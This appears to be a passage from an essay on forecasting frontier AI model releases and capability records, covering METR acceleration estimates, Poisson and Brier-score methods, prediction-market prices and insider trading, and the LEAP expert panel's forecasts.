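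There are good reasons to doubt that the whole field has sped up as much as Anthropic has. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. Ramez Naam's analysis of Mythos Preview, included in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, found that the model broke Anthropic's trend but not the trend across companies. On his reading, Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them, which looks like acceleration only if OpenAI is left out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, disputes that the comparison is meaningful. METR's later figure of 1.4, which includes other companies, is consistent with Naam's finding.

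According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also notes that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

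Some of the acceleration may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. A company can increase its spending on a new method tenfold while that spending is small, but it can't keep doing so for long once the method takes up much of its budget.

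Whether a feedback loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each 10-point gain lets researchers work 20% faster. If the next 10 points take 10% more work, they arrive sooner than the last 10 did, but if they take 30% more, they arrive later. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of them several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the conclusion.

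For a forecast of record releases, the figure for all companies matters more than the one for Anthropic. But multiplying the base rate by 1.4 would count part of the speed-up twice, because the speed-up began around October 2025 and already affects 14 of the 27 months of data.

### How soon a forecaster would notice a doubled rate

The record series provides little evidence about acceleration. It has 6 records in the 13 months before October 2025 and 10 in the 14 months since, a 55% rise in the monthly rate. If the rate had never changed, at least 10 of the 16 records would fall in the later period about 27% of the time. A doubling of the rate in October 2025 would explain the split only slightly better than no change.

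The same test works on the most recent months. The 24 months to August 2026 averaged 0.54 records a month, and a doubled rate would be 1.08. The Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly the observed number of records under each:

| Period | Records | Chance at 0.54 a month | Chance at 1.08 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2026 | 3 | 14% | 22% |
| June to November 2026 | 4 | 18% | 11% |

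The three-month count favours a doubled rate by about 1.6 to 1, but the six-month count, which includes the quiet summer, favours the old rate by the same margin. A forecaster who looked only at the autumn could easily report an acceleration that the longer period doesn't support.

Suppose the rate doubled on 1 December 2026. A cautious forecaster might not conclude that it had risen until the count was so high that the old rate would produce it less than 5% of the time.

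| Months observed | Expected at the old rate | Expected at the doubled rate | Count needed | Chance of reaching it if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5 | 23% |
| 6 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 7 | 47% |
| 12 | 6.5 | 13 | 12 | 65% |

After six months, the forecaster would still have a slightly more than 50% chance of missing the change, and after a year, about a one in three chance. If records keep arriving more evenly than the Poisson model assumes, the forecaster would detect the change somewhat sooner.

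Waiting for proof that a rate has changed is a poor policy. For example, METR's original report on time horizons put the doubling time at seven months but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. Only six data points supported the faster pace, but a later update with more tasks and models also supported it. Someone who had waited for statistically secure evidence would have used the wrong pace for most of a year.

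A better approach is to give the faster rate some weight from the start. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the rate has doubled from 0.59 records a month, the estimate for the next month is

0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 69% = 52%

Each month's count then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether the rate has changed. A mistaken suspicion that it has changed throws the forecast off by only a few percentage points until later counts correct it.

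### Chance and consequence

Even a perfect probability doesn't measure how much an event matters. For the misuse of AI systems in cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They then scale the result by how the developer releases the model, since people can copy and modify a model with openly available weights, while a company can monitor access to one that it hosts. The formula doesn't include the frontier event that a forecaster predicts. A record-setting release could leave all three quantities almost unchanged, and a cheap model that sets no record could raise the number of attempts.

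In an estimate of expected harm, the size of the harm is often the least certain term. Anterola and colleagues put the worldwide damage from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Raising a forecast from 45% to 50% increases the expected harm by a ninth, which is very small compared with that tenfold range.

Whether a precaution against a rare event is worth its cost can depend on how much damage the event would do. Suppose two people agree that a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening next month, and that a $10 million precaution would prevent it. One expects $100 billion of damage, which makes the expected loss $100 million and the precaution well worth buying. The other expects $1 billion of damage, so the precaution would cost ten times the expected loss of $1 million.

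## How well release dates and jumps have been forecast

The 42% estimate for a record release used data up to 31 August 2026, so it can be tested against the three months since then. Albright could mark each item on Kahn and Wiener's list of inventions right or wrong, but a single forecast of 42% is compatible with a month with or without a record, so forecasters need a score for probabilities.

### The Brier score

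The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common one in 1950, for weather forecasts. The score for one forecast is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. September 2026 had a record, so a forecast of 42% scores (0.42 − 1)² = 0.336. An empty September would have given 0.42² = 0.176. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all forecasts.

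The rule rewards honesty. If the true chance is p, the expected score of a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The last term is zero only when f equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse. The term p(1 − p) is the expected score of someone who knows only the true chance.

Thirteen of the 24 months to August had a record. A constant forecast of 54% would have scored 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25, over the 24 months, almost the same as a constant 50%. To show skill, a forecaster has to beat the constant base-rate forecast, which requires giving higher chances in months with records than in months without.

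Lower Brier scores are better, and for rare events even an uninformative forecast gets a very low one. If trend breaks come in 2% of months, someone who always forecasts 0% scores 0.02, slightly worse than someone who always forecasts 2%. People can be misled because 0.02 looks like an excellent score.

### Three months of results

September and November 2026 had new records, and October had none. The table compares five ways of forecasting those months. Both hazard forecasts, which depend on how long the record has stood, use only the 12 gaps between records known at the end of August.

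| Forecast | September | October | November | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson estimate | 42% | 42% | 42% | 0.283 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Share of past months with a record | 54% | 54% | 54% | 0.238 |
| Hazard, gamma distribution | 77% | 58% | 72% | 0.156 |
| Hazard, simple counts | 100% | 70% | 33% | 0.311 |

The 42% estimate did worse than a coin toss. It also does worse on the 24 months it was calculated from, with a score of 0.263, because the records were evenly spaced and so fell in more months than the Poisson model predicts.

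The two versions of the hazard forecast ranked first and last. They differ most in November, when the record was already 59 days old. Only three earlier gaps had lasted that long, and one of them ended within the next 30 days, so the version that counts past gaps gives 33%. The version that uses a gamma distribution gives 72%. Anyone who chose between them after seeing the results could make the hazard look like the best method or the worst. The monthly score also leaves out the gamma distribution's worst failure, the two-day gap in September, because a month with two records counts as a single yes.

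Three months is too short a period to judge a monthly forecast. Even if the true chance were exactly 42% every month, a 42% forecast would score worse than a constant 50% forecast over three months 38% of the time. It would need about 410 months, or 34 years, to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

Forecasts of jumps are even harder to test. The same data gave a 12% monthly chance of a gain of 3 points or more, and only November had one. The forecast scores 0.268, nearly all of it from November. At 12% a month, the chance of at least one such gain in three months is 32%, so the result is not very surprising.

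October's "no" also depends on the date rule. A forecaster who used the Artificial Analysis index and counted restricted previews, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's, would have scored October as a yes.

### What traders expected from OpenAI

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 86 cents means roughly an 86% chance. In mid-May 2026, three weeks after GPT-5.5's release, Polymarket's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by...?* showed prices for three deadlines. These prices changed a few days later. The outcomes in the last column are based on release dates in Epoch AI's table, which lists the GPT-5.6 family, released on 9 July, as OpenAI's next models after early May.

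| Deadline | Price in mid-May | A few days later | New model by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 36% | 17% | No |
| 30 June | 86% | 82% | No |
| 30 September | 93% | 93% | Yes |

The differences between the prices in mid-May implied that traders saw a 50% chance of a June release and only a 7% chance of one from July to September, when the release happened.

This was an error of timing, and a simple rule based on past gaps would have led to the same one. All five of OpenAI's gaps between main models since GPT-5 had lasted at least 22 days, and four had ended by day 68, which for GPT-5.6 fell on 30 June. That gives an 80% chance of release by then, but GPT-5.6 took 77 days. A Poisson estimate from the same gaps gives 59%, which would have been a smaller error.

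Someone who correctly forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's release date would have been wrong to forecast a record as well, because the model didn't set one. The market's rules require public access to a new frontier model, which a related contract defines as one that OpenAI describes as among its most capable. The bet therefore depends on how OpenAI labels the model, not on the model's score.

Few people set these prices, so a price may be one confident person's opinion. Trading in the June contract totaled about $2,300 by the first date and $2,500 by the second, so the price fell from 86% to 82% on less than $200 of trading. The related contract, on whether OpenAI's next frontier model would arrive on exactly 21 December 2025, had 60 traders and $16,000 of volume, according to Struct's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model on December 21*.

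One missed deadline doesn't show that the traders were badly calibrated. Traders are well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Distinguishing a true frequency of 80% from 60% takes around 30 independent questions, each priced at the same distance from its deadline. Three deadlines for the same model aren't independent, because one delay can make it miss all three. The same standard applies to Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and to Metaculus, where people forecast for points.

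### The long wait for GPT-5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 877 days after GPT-4, and people had expected it much earlier. In March 2024 Business Insider reported, citing unnamed sources, that it would probably arrive in the middle of that year.

A forecaster who read that report and gave GPT-5 a 25% chance of release in every month from April 2024 would have had an average Brier score of 0.092 over the 17 months to August 2025 (lower is better). Someone who said 0% every month would have scored 0.059, despite being completely wrong in the last month. The 25% forecasts scored worse overall because they were too high in each of the first 16 months.

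The forecasts were wrong more about when OpenAI would use the name "GPT-5" than about when models would improve. Nine other models, six of them from OpenAI, set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a bet on "a better model than GPT-4" would have paid out long before a bet on "GPT-5".

### Which company leads at the end of the month

Bets on who will have the best model at the end of a month require forecasting how good a new model will be as well as when it will be released. In August 2025, Polymarket traders favoured OpenAI for that month until GPT-5 launched, then switched heavily to Google within hours. They had expected the launch but overestimated how much better the model would be.

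The outcome of a bet on which company has the best model at the end of a month can also change at the last moment. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index from Claude Opus 5.5 by a single point in late October 2026. Whether Google "had the best model" at the end of that month depends on whether the bet's rules accept a restricted preview, which even a careful forecast of model quality can't predict.

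The index itself can move too. In September Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 equal, at 53. On the new version of the index that Tom's Hardware describes, Astra is eight points ahead. A forecaster who expected the tie to last could have been right about both models and lost the bet because the tests had changed. (The settings at which the models ran may explain part of the difference.)

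### Trading by insiders

Some people betting on release dates may already know them. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed someone for using confidential information on prediction markets. The company hasn't named the person or disclosed the trades, so it isn't publicly known whether the trades concerned a model release.

The analytics firm Unusual Whales used Polymarket's public transaction records to flag 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets (the pseudonymous accounts that traders use) around OpenAI events, including the launch of GPT-5. In one case, 13 new wallets bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. That sum is about 40 times the total volume of the May market on OpenAI's next model.

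GPT-5.2 is the case closest to a record release. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts bet on a new OpenAI model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The bettors may have had inside information, but the timing of their bets is weak evidence of it, because The Verge had already reported that the model was due around 9 December and an attentive reader could have placed the same bet.

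Insider trading can make prices more accurate. Suppose public information supports a 40% chance of a launch this week, and an employee who knows the date buys shares until the price reaches 90 cents. When the launch happens, the price's squared error is 0.01 instead of 0.36. This helps a customer who only wants to know when the model is coming. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes a more serious case, in which insiders' bets reveal military plans to anyone who watches the market.

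But that accuracy is not evidence that outsiders can foresee releases, because the price reflected the employee's knowledge of the release schedule. A study that found such markets very accurate could not show how much of that accuracy came from public reasoning.

Comparing market prices at different times before a release helps a little in distinguishing outside foresight from leaked information. A company may fix a launch date only weeks ahead, so an insider has less information to trade on two months before a release than two days before. Leaks or public announcements are the likely cause when prices are accurate only in the last few days. If prices beat the base rate a month or more ahead, outside foresight becomes more plausible, although employees also know about delays.

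Prediction platforms are now trying to keep insiders out, as ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes. If they succeed, prices just before a launch will probably become less accurate and better reflect what outsiders can work out.

### The expert panel

The most systematic forecasts of AI capability levels come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The panel includes more than 300 experts from universities, AI companies and elsewhere, about 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and some 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to question the same people every month for three years, which would show who changes their mind and when.

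The experts disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and about half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. They also found that the vast majority of forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence.

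Early results suggest that the median expert underestimates AI progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the median forecast was 14% and the actual score was 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes from recent benchmark results that the underestimate is substantial.

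An error like that concerns the size of gains, but it is smaller than it looks. On the S-shaped curve that links ECI scores to benchmark results, going from 14% to 33% takes between 3 and 6 ECI points if the benchmark's slope is between 0.2 and 0.34, the values used in earlier examples. At 14 points a year, that is three to five months of progress. The experts may have been roughly right about where models were heading but expected them to get there a few months later than they did.

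Early results are also biased, because a question such as "will this happen by 2030?" can resolve before its deadline only if the answer is yes. In a new forecasting panel, the first such questions to resolve will therefore make forecasters seem to expect events too late, even if they are well calibrated over the full period. Questions about a value on a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of a given year, avoid this problem.

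The panel's best-known forecasts can't be scored yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

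Letting panellists' later judgement decide the answer has already caused confusion. In one question, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that a "rapid" scenario for 2030 best matched events. A critic in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the institute had reported this figure as a probability. Someone could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording, but the answers still can't be turned into probabilities for a Brier score.

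The panel also forecasts METR's time horizon. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring of 2026. If METR adds longer tasks, a forecast based on the old set could be wrong because the test changed. None of the panel's questions described here is about whether a record will be set in a given month, so the panel's errors give no direct reason to change the 45% estimate for December.
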